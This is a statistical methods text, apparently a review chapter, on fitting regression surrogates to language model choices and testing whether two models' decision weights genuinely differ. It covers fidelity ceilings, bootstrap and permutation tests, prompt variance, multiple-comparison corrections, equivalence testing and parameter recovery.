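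All three measures depend on how consistent the language model is. When two products are one step apart on each attribute, toy model A picks the better but more expensive one 73% of the time. Even the correct equation can predict only 73% of those choices, with a pseudo R² of 0.16. So a low value can mean either that the surrogate is wrong or that the language model is inconsistent.

Running the same cases twice helps distinguish the two. If a model repeats its choice between two options in a share a of cases, the accuracy of the best possible surrogate lies between

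a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If a model gives the same answer on two runs 80% of the time, the ceiling on a regression's accuracy is between 80% and 89%. The ceiling is lowest when the model always gives the same answer on some cases and picks at random, with even odds, on the rest, and highest when it is equally consistent on every case. For scores, the highest possible R² is the correlation ρ between the two runs, as long as the noise is independent and equally large in both. Averaging k runs raises this ceiling to kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so averaging three runs raises a ceiling from 0.80 to 0.92.

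The ceiling on a surrogate's fidelity can differ a lot between models on the same task. Blumer and colleagues broke down the variance in the choices between names and attributed 92% to sampling and other residual noise for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 51% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the residual may be structure that their breakdown missed, but a surrogate could probably explain much more of Claude's behaviour than of Gemini's. If surrogates for the two models had the same fidelity, Claude's would be missing more of the behaviour it could have explained.

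A researcher should therefore compare each surrogate with its own ceiling, and perhaps also with a flexible method such as a random forest. If the forest does much better than the regression on held-out cases, the regression is missing interactions or curved relationships. If neither comes near the ceiling, an attribute is probably missing. Reusens and colleagues excluded four small models that the regression described badly. This protects the comparison, but its conclusions then apply only to models that the regression describes well.

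### Why a good fit can hide the wrong weights

High fidelity is weak evidence that the form of the regression is correct. Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, fitted an additive model to each of five sets of human judgements known not to be additive. The correlations between predictions and data ranged from .964 to .9997. In one experiment, people judged the average greyness of two chips, and changing the left chip had more than twice as much effect with some right-hand chips as with others. The additive model's predictions still correlated .983 with their judgements. Anderson adds that work with Shanteau on weak inference from linear models found similar correlations even when interactions reversed the direction of an effect.

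A model that gets only the direction of each effect right can still correlate highly with the data, so Anderson recommends testing the data's deviations from the model instead of relying on the correlation. In a full factorial design, the researcher plots the average response against one attribute, with a separate line for each level of another. If the effects are additive, the lines are parallel apart from noise, and an analysis of variance can test whether they are.

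With thousands of cases, such a test will detect deviations too small to matter. Anderson's rule is to accept a model when the deviations are statistically significant but unimportant, because their significance shows that the test was sensitive enough. By this rule, the small subgroup differences in the Gemini hiring study would not justify rejecting its linear surrogate as a general description, though they might matter for fairness.

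The response scale can also make lines non-parallel. In the greyness experiment, judgements were additive when people used ordinary ratings but not when they used another numerical method. Similarly, a language model that gives most good applicants close to 100 points would appear to value a degree less in strong applicants. If the lines cross, however, stretching the scale cannot make them parallel.

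Comparing the fit of two equations does not reliably identify the right one either. In *The Devil Rides Again*, Birnbaum (1973) invented two noiseless data sets in which the wrong equation fit better. In the first, the attributes were multiplied, and an additive equation correlated .930 with the data while a multiplicative one correlated .899. In the second, the attributes were added, and the correlations were .933 for the additive equation and .998 for the multiplicative one.

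The second result came from the attributes' units. The response rose by one point each time an attribute doubled. The additive equation assumed a straight line, while researchers fit the multiplicative one by taking logarithms, which happened to suit the doubling. An additive regression with a separate variable for each attribute level would have fitted the second data set perfectly. The same problem could easily arise with prices. If one language model responds to differences in euros and another to percentage differences, the same equation would describe one of them badly.

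Even when the regression has the correct form, quite different weights can produce similar predictions. Suppose a model puts weights of 3, 2 and 1 on three standardised attributes. The table shows how closely its scores correlate with those from two other sets of weights, depending on the correlation between each pair of attributes.

| Other set of weights | Attributes correlated at −0.2 | Uncorrelated | Correlated at 0.5 |
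|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | .87 | .93 | .98 |
| 1, 2, 3 | .50 | .71 | .92 |

If the attributes correlate at 0.5, as they easily might in real CVs, a surrogate with the priorities reversed still correlates at 0.92 with the model. If the attributes correlate at −0.2, which is about what a trade-off-only design produces, the surrogate's correlation with the model falls to 0.50. Identifying the right weights therefore depends more on the choice of cases than on the fit statistic.

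Psychologists noticed this in the 1970s while predicting real outcomes. In Dawes's example, an equally weighted sum of graduate students' test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated .48 with their professors' later ratings of them. Equal weights predicted better than weights fitted to half of the students and tested on the rest. In his talk *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reported that even random weights outpredicted human judges as long as their signs were correct. He and Bernard Corrigan made the same point in work published in 1974. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants good predictions, but it also means that good predictions can't show that a particular set of weights is correct.

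*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines what a surrogate can leave unexplained. Its "linearity score", λ, is the fidelity R² of the best linear surrogate for a neural network. For a network that predicts medical insurance costs, λ was 0.92, so the surrogate reproduced most of the network's behaviour. On the actual costs, the network's R² was 0.87 and the surrogate's was 0.67, while a linear regression trained directly on those costs reached 0.78. The network's advantage over the simple regression was in the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate did not reproduce.

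A regression can describe the network well even if it predicts real costs poorly. But two language models with a λ of 0.92 could have nearly identical regression weights and differ mainly in the 8% that the regressions don't capture. λ also depends on the cases. For a network that predicts Californian house prices, λ was about 0.65 for the middle of the income range and 0.29 for the lowest tenth. Researchers should therefore report λ separately for any group of cases they draw conclusions about.

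### Distill-and-Compare and its test for missing attributes

Tan and colleagues deal with thresholds and curves by using a more flexible surrogate. Their mimic model, fitted to a black box's risk scores, and their outcome model, fitted to what actually happened, both have the form

g(y) = h₀ + Σ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each hᵢ is a curve that the software learns from the data, so the effect of age can rise, level off and fall. Each hᵢⱼ is an interaction between two attributes. Because each model is a sum of these terms, we can compare two models by subtracting their matching terms. The mimic model's curve for age minus the outcome model's curve shows at which ages the black box assigns more risk than the outcomes justify. Two decision trees or random forests would be much harder to compare, because they have no matching parts to subtract.

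The subtraction only works if both models use the same data, attributes and scale. A risk score from the Chicago police was almost flat up to about 350 and then rose sharply with the actual risk, so Tan and colleagues first transformed it to be linearly related to the outcomes. They also refitted both models on many different splits of the data to get a confidence interval for each difference. The Chicago score also provided a check on the method, because the police said it used eight of the 16 attributes given to the mimic model. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight.

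They then applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used to predict reoffending. ProPublica journalists had obtained the data from a county in Florida. The mimic and outcome models agreed closely on the effect of previous offences. But COMPAS rated African Americans as higher risk, and white people as lower risk, than the outcomes suggested. It also overstated the risk for women relative to men, and rated 18- and 19-year-olds, who had some of the highest reoffending rates, as low risk.

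These differences could be artefacts if COMPAS uses information that is missing from the data. Tan and colleagues test for this by correlating the mimic model's errors with the outcome model's errors. If COMPAS takes employment into account, for example, and employment affects reoffending but isn't in the data, both models will tend to make larger errors for the same people. For COMPAS, the 95% interval for this correlation was 0.10 to 0.13. For the other three scores they audited, the interval included zero or came very close to it.

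The correlation for COMPAS is small, but other evidence suggests the same thing. No surrogate, whether linear, curved or a random forest, had a typical error below about 2 points on COMPAS's ten-point scale. Training the mimic model on 3,000 more people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, so a lack of data was probably not the main problem. The differences in race and gender are therefore good reasons to investigate COMPAS further, but the data don't establish what causes them.

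To compare two language models, a researcher can replace the outcomes with the second model's decisions and subtract the curves in the same way. Correlated errors would then suggest that both models respond to something missing from the regression. They could also mean that the regression has the wrong form for both, so it makes sense to add interactions before looking for new attributes. The test would miss an attribute that only one of the models uses, because the errors would be uncorrelated. This is a serious gap, since the comparison is meant to find such differences.

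### When no single ordering fits

The choice regressions described so far give each option a single value and treat everything else as noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: choosing the funnier of two jokes, the person a self-driving car should sacrifice, the larger of two American cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. Every model compared every pair many times, in both orders and with four versions of the instructions.

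If each option has one value plus independent noise of the same kind, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. It must then pick A over C at least 70% of the time, because A is further ahead of C than of B. If it does so only 55% of the time, there is a deficit of 15 percentage points. In symbols, whenever p(A, B) and p(B, C) are both at least one half,

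p(A, C) ≥ max(p(A, B), p(B, C))

A large enough violation rules out any regression that computes a value for each option separately and adds this kind of noise, whatever its weights and however many attributes, curves or interactions the value includes.

Random sampling produces some deficits even when the rule holds, so Chawla and colleagues simulated how large those deficits would be. They ranked the items by average win rate and fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' win rates into a probability of choosing the first. The curve could have any shape as long as it never fell. They then generated 1,000 artificial data sets from it and compared the average deficit in each with the average deficit in the real data.

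The real deficits were significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. This remained true when Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately, so position effects and prompt changes can't fully explain the difference. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

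The median excess was 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The second figure is statistically significant but too small to matter in a regression. It could also come from the test itself, which approximates gaps in the underlying values by gaps in win rates.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several orderings, each of which is consistent. Suppose it ranks A above B above C in 60% of its answers, and C above A above B in the other 40%. It then picks A over B every time but picks A over C only 60% of the time, a deficit of 40 points, although neither ordering contains any contradiction. Their mixture model gives each ordering k its own share πₖ of the answers, its own score θ for every item and its own rate αₖ of purely random choices:

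P(i over j) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^−(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ))]

They allowed up to five orderings and calculated the effective number of orderings as exp(−Σ πₖ log πₖ), where πₖ is the share of ordering k. Three equally common orderings give 3, and a 90% to 10% split between two orderings gives about 1.4.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
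| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

\* The estimation did not converge properly.

To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues repeatedly held out a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest. In most combinations, the mixture predicted the held-out choices at least as well as a single ordering, with or without random choices. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The effective number can therefore be high without predictions improving much, since it reached 3.49 for jokes and 4.86 for populations.

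The mixture does not explain all of the inconsistency either. OLMo 3 7B had some of the largest deficits on half-lives, with a median excess of 7.7 points, but fitting the mixture revealed only one ordering there. Something else must be causing those violations. Perhaps the model uses different features for different pairs of isotopes.

The separate orderings don't always represent different values either. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the 19th largest American city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues describe this as structured confusion about particular items. A regression on the cities' attributes would probably treat it as noise.

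Their most relevant result for comparing models is that how closely two models agree overall may not match how closely their separate orderings agree. On the moral dilemmas, Qwen 3.6 35B and GPT-OSS 20B ranked people similarly overall, but some of their orderings conflicted. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B ranked people differently overall but had some orderings in common. A surrogate fitted to all of a model's answers would describe only the overall ranking. That is enough to predict how often the model makes each choice, but a user who asks once gets an answer from just one of the orderings.

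The shared orderings should be interpreted cautiously. DeepSeek has about five orderings on this task and GPT-OSS about four, so a few of the roughly 20 pairs could be similar by chance. The method is also least reliable near the maximum of five orderings, which is close to DeepSeek's 4.89. In tests on artificial data, it recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five, particularly for the rarer ones.

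Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't distinguish a mixture of orderings from a single ordering whose noise is correlated across items. Such noise could arise, for example, if a model sometimes overrates all the children in the moral dilemmas at once. They also have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the models, and suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

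## Testing whether two models really differ

Two runs of the same language model usually produce slightly different regression weights, so a gap between two models' weights doesn't by itself show that they decide differently. A researcher can test whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, but must first define "no difference".

### Three null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the claim of no difference that a test tries to reject. Three are useful for comparing language models:

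| Null hypothesis | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Same decisions | On every case, both models choose each option with the same probability | Permutation test |
| Same weights and same scale | Both regressions have the same coefficients | Joint test of all the δ's in the pooled regression |
| Same weights up to scale | One model's weights are a constant multiple of the other's | Scale-factor test |

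Each hypothesis implies the ones below it, so rejecting the last, "same weights up to scale", rejects all three. Toy model A's weights (2 and 1) are twice toy model B's (1 and 0.5), so the two models satisfy only "same weights up to scale". Models A and C satisfy none of the three hypotheses.

Two models can have the same regression weights and still make different choices. Suppose one shopping agent prefers short product descriptions and another prefers long ones. A regression on only price and rating could give both agents the same weights, even though they buy different products on many pages.

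### "Significant for one model but not the other"

In the shopping study, Allouah and colleagues estimated that a "Sponsored" tag had a weight of −0.135 for Claude Sonnet 4, with a standard error of 0.068, and −0.248 for GPT-4.1, with a standard error of 0.072. At the 1% level, the tag's effect is significant for GPT-4.1 but not for Claude. It is tempting to conclude that GPT-4.1 dislikes advertising more, but neither of those tests compares the two models. To do that, we divide the difference by its own standard error. If the estimates are independent, this is

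z = (0.248 − 0.135) / √(0.068² + 0.072²) = 0.113 / 0.099 ≈ 1.1

A z of 1.1 or more in either direction would occur about 25% of the time if the true weights were equal, so the data are compatible with no difference.

The same thing happens with the "Only X remaining" tag. Its weight was −0.342 (standard error 0.098) for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is clearly significant, and −0.105 (0.099) for GPT-4.1, which is not. The z for the difference is only 1.7, so the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level.

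An effect is often significant for one model but not the other even when the two models are identical. If a study has a 50% chance of detecting the effect in each model, and the models' errors are independent, this happens half the time. With an 80% chance of detection, it happens 32% of the time.

Two models can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, so checking for overlap can miss a significant difference. When the two estimates have equal standard errors, the difference between them becomes significant at 2.8 standard errors, but the intervals overlap until it reaches 3.9.

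### Repeated answers and shared cases

The standard errors in these calculations depend on what counts as an independent observation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a model's average score into two parts:

variance = (V_cases + V_answers / K) / n

Here n is the number of cases and K is the number of answers per case. V_cases is how much the model's expected score varies from case to case, and V_answers is how much its answers vary within a case. Repeating cases reduces only the variance that comes from V_answers. In Miller's example, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cases, so V_cases is 1/12 and V_answers is 1/6. A second answer to every case cuts the variance by a third, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two-thirds. Treating ten answers per case as independent would give a standard error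 half its true size.

The error in a surrogate's weights depends on what the regression leaves out. If the attributes explain everything except random sampling, repeated answers to the same case are as informative as answers to new cases with the same attributes. Repeated answers add no information if the model always answers a case the same way. Researchers rarely know where a model falls between these extremes, so it is safer to treat each case, rather than each answer, as the unit of analysis.

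Lowering the temperature does not solve this. In Miller's example, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, which raises V_cases from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of a single answer at the original temperature, but repeated sampling can no longer reduce it.

Showing both models the same cases does help, because the data are then paired. If the two models' estimates have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is

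√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Allouah and colleagues generated one set of 500 pages for each of eight product categories, so the estimates for different models are probably correlated. If the correlation, r, were 0.5, the standard error of the difference for the "Sponsored" tag would fall from 0.099 to 0.070 and z would rise to 1.6. The difference would be significant at the 5% level only if r were above about 0.66. The published estimates don't include r, but a pooled regression with standard errors clustered by page would account for the correlation.

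How much pairing helps varies. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) describes a coding benchmark with 164 questions, where two models' scores must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant without pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging several answers per question as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps so much because, in most of the benchmarks Wang analysed, variation in a model's answers to the same question added more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions did. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) found a smaller benefit from pairing alone. With six models and 1,497 shared questions, pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 0.016 to 0.013, and five of the 15 pairs of models differed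 significantly with or without it.

### Resampling whole cases

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on data sets drawn from the original one. To compare two models:

1. Draw n cases at random from the n original cases, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each case drawn, keep all the answers from both models, including repetitions, paraphrases and reversed orders.
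3. Refit both regressions and record the difference between the models.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The standard deviation of the recorded differences is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

The bootstrap resamples whole cases, each with all its answers, so it accounts for both the repetitions and the pairing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses it to check whether retraining changes how a model behaves. The test of self-interested behaviour has 30 questions with six paraphrases each, and Kaplan resamples the 30 questions, not the 180 paraphrases. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes the same kind of resampling.

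Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, since a formula gives the same result. The bootstrap is more useful for willingness to pay or shares of the total weight, whose standard errors are harder to derive. A very consistent model's choices may separate perfectly in some resampled data sets, so the researcher needs to apply the same penalty on large weights in every resample and for both models.

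The unit of resampling also determines how far the conclusion extends. In the shopping study, all 500 pages in a category show the same eight products. Resampling pages shows how much the result might change with other pages of those products. To generalise to other kinds of products, the researcher would have to resample categories, and the interval would be rough because there are only eight categories.

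### Swapping the model labels

If two models make the same decisions, it doesn't matter which answers carry which model's name. A permutation test uses this fact:

1. Calculate a measure of the difference between the models, such as the sum of the squared differences between their weights.
2. For each case, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two models' labels on all the answers to that case.
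3. Refit the regressions and calculate the measure again.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the original, counting the original as one of them.

Swapping within cases keeps the pairing intact, because each case still has one set of answers from each model. It also doesn't require the regression to have the right form.

The sign test is a simple version that one can do by hand. Suppose two models disagree on 60 of 300 pairs of products, and model 1 picks the cheaper product in 40 of those 60. If both models were equally likely to pick the cheaper product, we would expect model 1 to pick it in about 30 of the 60, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 20 would then be about 1%.

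A permutation test also detects differences in noise, because its null hypothesis is that the two models make the same decisions. With enough cases, the test will reject this hypothesis for toy models A and B. They do decide differently, so the rejection is correct, but it would be wrong to infer that they trade quality against price differently.

Measuring the difference in weight shares reduces the test's sensitivity to noise but doesn't eliminate it. Swapping labels mixes the two models' answers, so both shuffled data sets have about the same amount of noise, while the real data sets have different amounts. For a claim about trade-offs, a bootstrap interval for the difference in shares or the scale-factor test is safer.

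### How much a model differs from itself

A small p-value shows that two sets of answers differ by more than sampling error. The difference could still come from the date, the wording or the order of the options, so the researcher should also measure how much each model's answers vary when these change.

The simplest baseline is to run the same model twice. Kaplan did this for 40 versions and settings of two models. On self-interest, the 95% interval for the difference between the two runs excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. If many more had excluded zero, the intervals would have been too narrow.

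A model can also change over time while keeping the same name. When Allouah and colleagues repeated their experiment after about seven weeks, Gemini 2.5 Flash's weight on being in the top row had risen from 0.344 to 0.659, a change of more than five standard errors. Comparisons between two models should therefore use answers collected over the same period.

The rerun also weakens the case for a difference on the "Sponsored" tag. GPT-4.1's weight moved from −0.248 to −0.348, a change of 0.100, nearly as large as the original gap of 0.113 between the two models. Claude's published weight in the rerun is −0.330, which would almost close the gap, but that figure may be a misprint because its significance marking doesn't match its standard error.

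To check whether paraphrasing the prompt or reversing the options changes the weights, the researcher fits the regression separately to each version and compares the results. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) suits this comparison well because it presents each moral scenario to 22 models in three equivalent question forms and two orders, ten times each, for 60 answers per model and scenario. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) also presents every choice in both orders. If reversing the options changes a model's weight on price, a difference between two models' price weights that is smaller than that change is hard to interpret.

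### Prompt variation and model variation

In several recent studies, minor rewording made little difference. *EconEvals* (2025) varied the name of the person in an economic choice task 36 ways, and six models' scores changed relatively little, though changing a name is a mild test. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama 3.3 70B which of two countries it preferred, 63,000 times for each set of wordings. Paraphrasing the instructions moved its preferences far less than changing the context, for example from a news article to a Reddit post. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' moral judgements were fairly robust to superficial changes but very sensitive to the story's point of view.

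But wording can matter a lot. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much assertive phrasing sways models' answers to questions about African-language content. The average effect was 42.5 percentage points with one type of prompt, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with a third. In a separate test in Twi, a Ghanaian language, a paraphrase cut how often Qwen3 8B gave the suggested answer from 70.8% to 4.2% of cases.

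Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, compared the sources of variation directly. They gave 12 models ten versions of a request for unusual uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 answers to each. The table shows how much of the variance each source explained:

| Source of variation | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
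|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeated answers to the same prompt | 11% | 34% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |

Prompts explained nearly as much of the variance in originality as models did. But some of these prompts did more than reword the request, for example by telling the model to act as a highly creative person, so paraphrases alone would probably have explained less. Creative writing also leaves more room for variation than a choice between two products.

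Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, used survey questions about values, which are closer to the judgements that researchers study with surrogates. They gave 12 models ten questions and varied the tone and wording of the instructions 30 ways. For each model and question, they divided the noise by the spread between models:

(SD across repeated answers + SD across prompts) / SD across models

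This ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 combinations, so one answer to one prompt often couldn't distinguish a model from the group average. Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, so the models may still be distinguishable. If all the noise came from independent variation across prompts, averaging over 30 prompts would reduce a ratio of 1 to about 0.18.

Collecting more cases with the same prompt doesn't have this effect, as Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. For the difference between two models, the variance is approximately

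V_cases / n + V_prompts / P

where P is the number of prompts, and V_cases and V_prompts now measure how much the gap between the models varies across cases and across prompts. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, a study with one prompt can't get the standard error below 0.10, even with a million cases. Nine prompts would lower that limit to 0.033. A bootstrap can include this uncertainty by resampling prompts as well as cases. *AfriSyCo* did so and got an average effect of 30.4 points with an interval from 20.7 to 42.0, though three types of prompt are too few to represent all possible wordings.

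If a researcher compares two models using only one prompt, the difference between them should be larger than the changes from rerunning the prompt, paraphrasing it and reversing the options. With several prompts, a smaller difference can still be convincing if it is consistent. Suppose price has a 33% share of one model's weights with one prompt and 39% with another, while a second model's shares are 36% and 42%. Changing the prompt raises the share by 6 points and changing the model raises it by only 3, but the second model's share is higher with both prompts.

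### Many attributes and many models

Twelve models form 66 pairs, so comparing every pair on seven attributes takes 462 tests. If all the models were identical, about 23 of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level. False positives are also common with fewer tests. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models compared on a single score, and at least one of the six pairwise comparisons was significant in 19% of runs.

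Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, that difference and all the remaining ones count as not significant. The table applies this to the tags and product attributes in the shopping study, treating the two models' estimates as independent:

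| Attribute | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | z (absolute) | p | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 4.913 | 8.300 | 9.8 | < 0.0001 | 0.0083 |
| Number of reviews (log) | 0.415 | 0.739 | 9.3 | < 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| "Overall Pick" tag | 1.060 | 0.802 | 2.3 | 0.023 | 0.0125 |
| "Sponsored" tag | −0.135 | −0.248 | 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.0167 |
| "Only X remaining" tag | −0.076 | −0.105 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.0250 |
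| Price (log) | −1.623 | −1.612 | 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.0500 |

The differences in ratings and reviews remain clearly significant after the correction. The difference in the "Overall Pick" tag would have been significant if tested alone, but isn't after the correction. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the two significant differences, because the weights on price are almost equal.

Simultaneous intervals also correct for multiple comparisons, and they show the size of each difference. For each bootstrap resample, the researcher calculates how many standard errors each attribute's difference has moved from its original estimate and records the largest distance. The 95th percentile of these distances replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. For six independent estimates it would be about 2.63, so the interval for the "Overall Pick" difference would run from −0.04 to 0.56.

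The correction has to cover every comparison the researcher made, including those left out of the paper, so *evalci* applies it to all pairs of models. It also offers the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results and suits an exploratory search for differences.

Results near a threshold remain fragile. In Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models, three of the five significant differences remained significant after the correction. In an equally defensible analysis, one of those three was no longer significant, with a p-value of 0.0034 against a threshold of 0.0033.

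### Showing that two models decide alike

A study may be too small to detect a real difference between two models, so a non-significant result doesn't show that they are the same. Kaplan calculates the smallest difference that a study would detect 80% of the time as 2.8 standard errors. For the "Sponsored" tag this is about 0.28, twice Claude's weight on the tag. To detect a true difference of 0.113 with the same reliability, the study would need about six times as many pages, or roughly 23,000 per model.

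As *Making 'null effects' informative* explains, no test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but a test can show that it is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses the smallest difference that would matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true difference is above the negative of this value and below the positive value. The models count as equivalent if both tests are significant, which happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the two bounds.

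Suppose a researcher had set the equivalence bounds for the shopping study at ±0.25. For price, the 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.18 to 0.20, so Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would count as equivalent. For the "Sponsored" tag, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.28, so the study shows neither a difference nor equivalence.

The smallest difference of interest is also useful when a result is significant. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether asking models for several weighted estimates instead of one changes their biases. Jhang published the hypotheses, the Holm corrections and the smallest effects of interest in advance. Of 45 tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, but only one of those effects was larger than the smallest effect of interest.

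To claim that two models weigh everything alike, a researcher has to show equivalence on every attribute. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because all of them have to succeed. It still wouldn't establish that the models make the same decisions, since they may differ in ways the regression leaves out. For that, the researcher can run each model twice and compare how often the models agree with each other and with themselves. For choices between two options,

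average self-agreement − agreement between models = average of (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities of choosing the first option in a case. The left side is zero only if the probabilities match on every case. Because the right side is squared, a small shortfall matters. If two models agree with themselves 85% of the time and with each other 84% of the time, their probabilities typically differ by about 10 percentage points. An equivalence bound on this shortfall should therefore be strict.

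A finding of equivalence also applies only to the settings tested. Kaplan trained one copy of Qwen3.5 9B on correct medical advice and another on advice that was three-quarters harmful. When the models reasoned before answering, the second copy gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest only 1.2 percentage points less often than the first (95% interval from 3.2 points less often to 1.4 points more often). With reasoning switched off, the gap between the two copies was 30 points.

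## Checks with known weights, altered cases and the models' own reports

The tests in the previous section show whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, but they depend on the cases and the regression being able to recover a model's weights. The most direct way to check this is to apply the method to choosers whose weights the researcher already knows.

### Simulated choosers

The cheapest choosers are simulated. *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes* describes the usual check, called parameter recovery, in four steps:

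1. Estimate weights from real answers.
2. Use those weights to generate artificial answers to the same cases.
3. Fit the regression to the artificial answers.
4. Compare the new estimates with the weights that generated the answers.

To check a comparison, the researcher simulates two choosers and keeps everything else as planned, including the number of cases, the treatment of unreadable answers and the significance tests. With the toy models from earlier sections, the results should be:

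| Simulated pair | Weights on quality and cheapness | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| A and a copy of A | 2 and 1; 2 and 1 | No difference |
| A and B | 2 and 1; 1 and 0.5 | Same trade-offs, more noise in B |
| A and C | 2 and 1; 1 and 2 | Opposite priorities |

Repeating each simulation 1,000 times gives the error rates. At the 5% level, A and its copy should differ significantly in about 50 runs, so 200 such runs would mean the standard errors are too small. Hoetker's simulations of unequal noise were a check of this kind. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, recommend simulating before collecting real data, while the researcher can still change the experiment.

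Recovered weights are less accurate when there are more weights to estimate or fewer answers to estimate them from. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), the correlation between true and recovered values fell from .97 with one parameter to .44 with nine. In *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition*, the correlation was above .97 for all six parameters of a model when each person had 25,000 simulated trials, but fell to .85 for one of them with 200 trials.

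A simulation can also be easier than the real task. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, had 12 language models choose between two defensible treatments in 50 medical cases. They coded whether each treatment promoted or violated four values (autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice) and estimated a weight w for each. They then converted the weights to shares:

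share of value v = e^(w_v/T) / (sum of e^(w/T) over all four values)

The constant T was set to 0.262, the value that best recovered the known shares of 500 simulated choosers. The recovered shares diverged from the true ones by an average of 0.0126 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

But each simulated chooser made 100 independent choices per case, so its noise largely averaged out. The real models answered each case ten times and mostly gave the same answer, which leaves little more than 50 separate decisions per model. A more realistic simulation would give each chooser a fixed deviation on each case that repetition does not average out.

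All the simulated choosers also had weights that added up to 1, so the check did not cover differences in scale. For a chooser with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the formula gives the top value a share of 41%, close to the correct 40%. If a second chooser makes the same trade-offs with half the noise, its estimated weights are twice as large, and the formula gives its top value 56%. Simulating such a pair would have revealed this artefact.

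Recovery also cannot detect errors in the coding of the cases, because the simulation uses the same codes to generate and analyse the answers. When Chandak and colleagues refitted the regressions with codes from a second group of physicians, the top value stayed the same for only 6 of the 12 models.

*A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), a study of travel choices, says that successful recovery supports several conclusions, including that "the cognitive assumptions hold" for real data. This conclusion goes too far, because simulated choosers are built to follow the equation. Recovery shows only that the method works if the equation is right.

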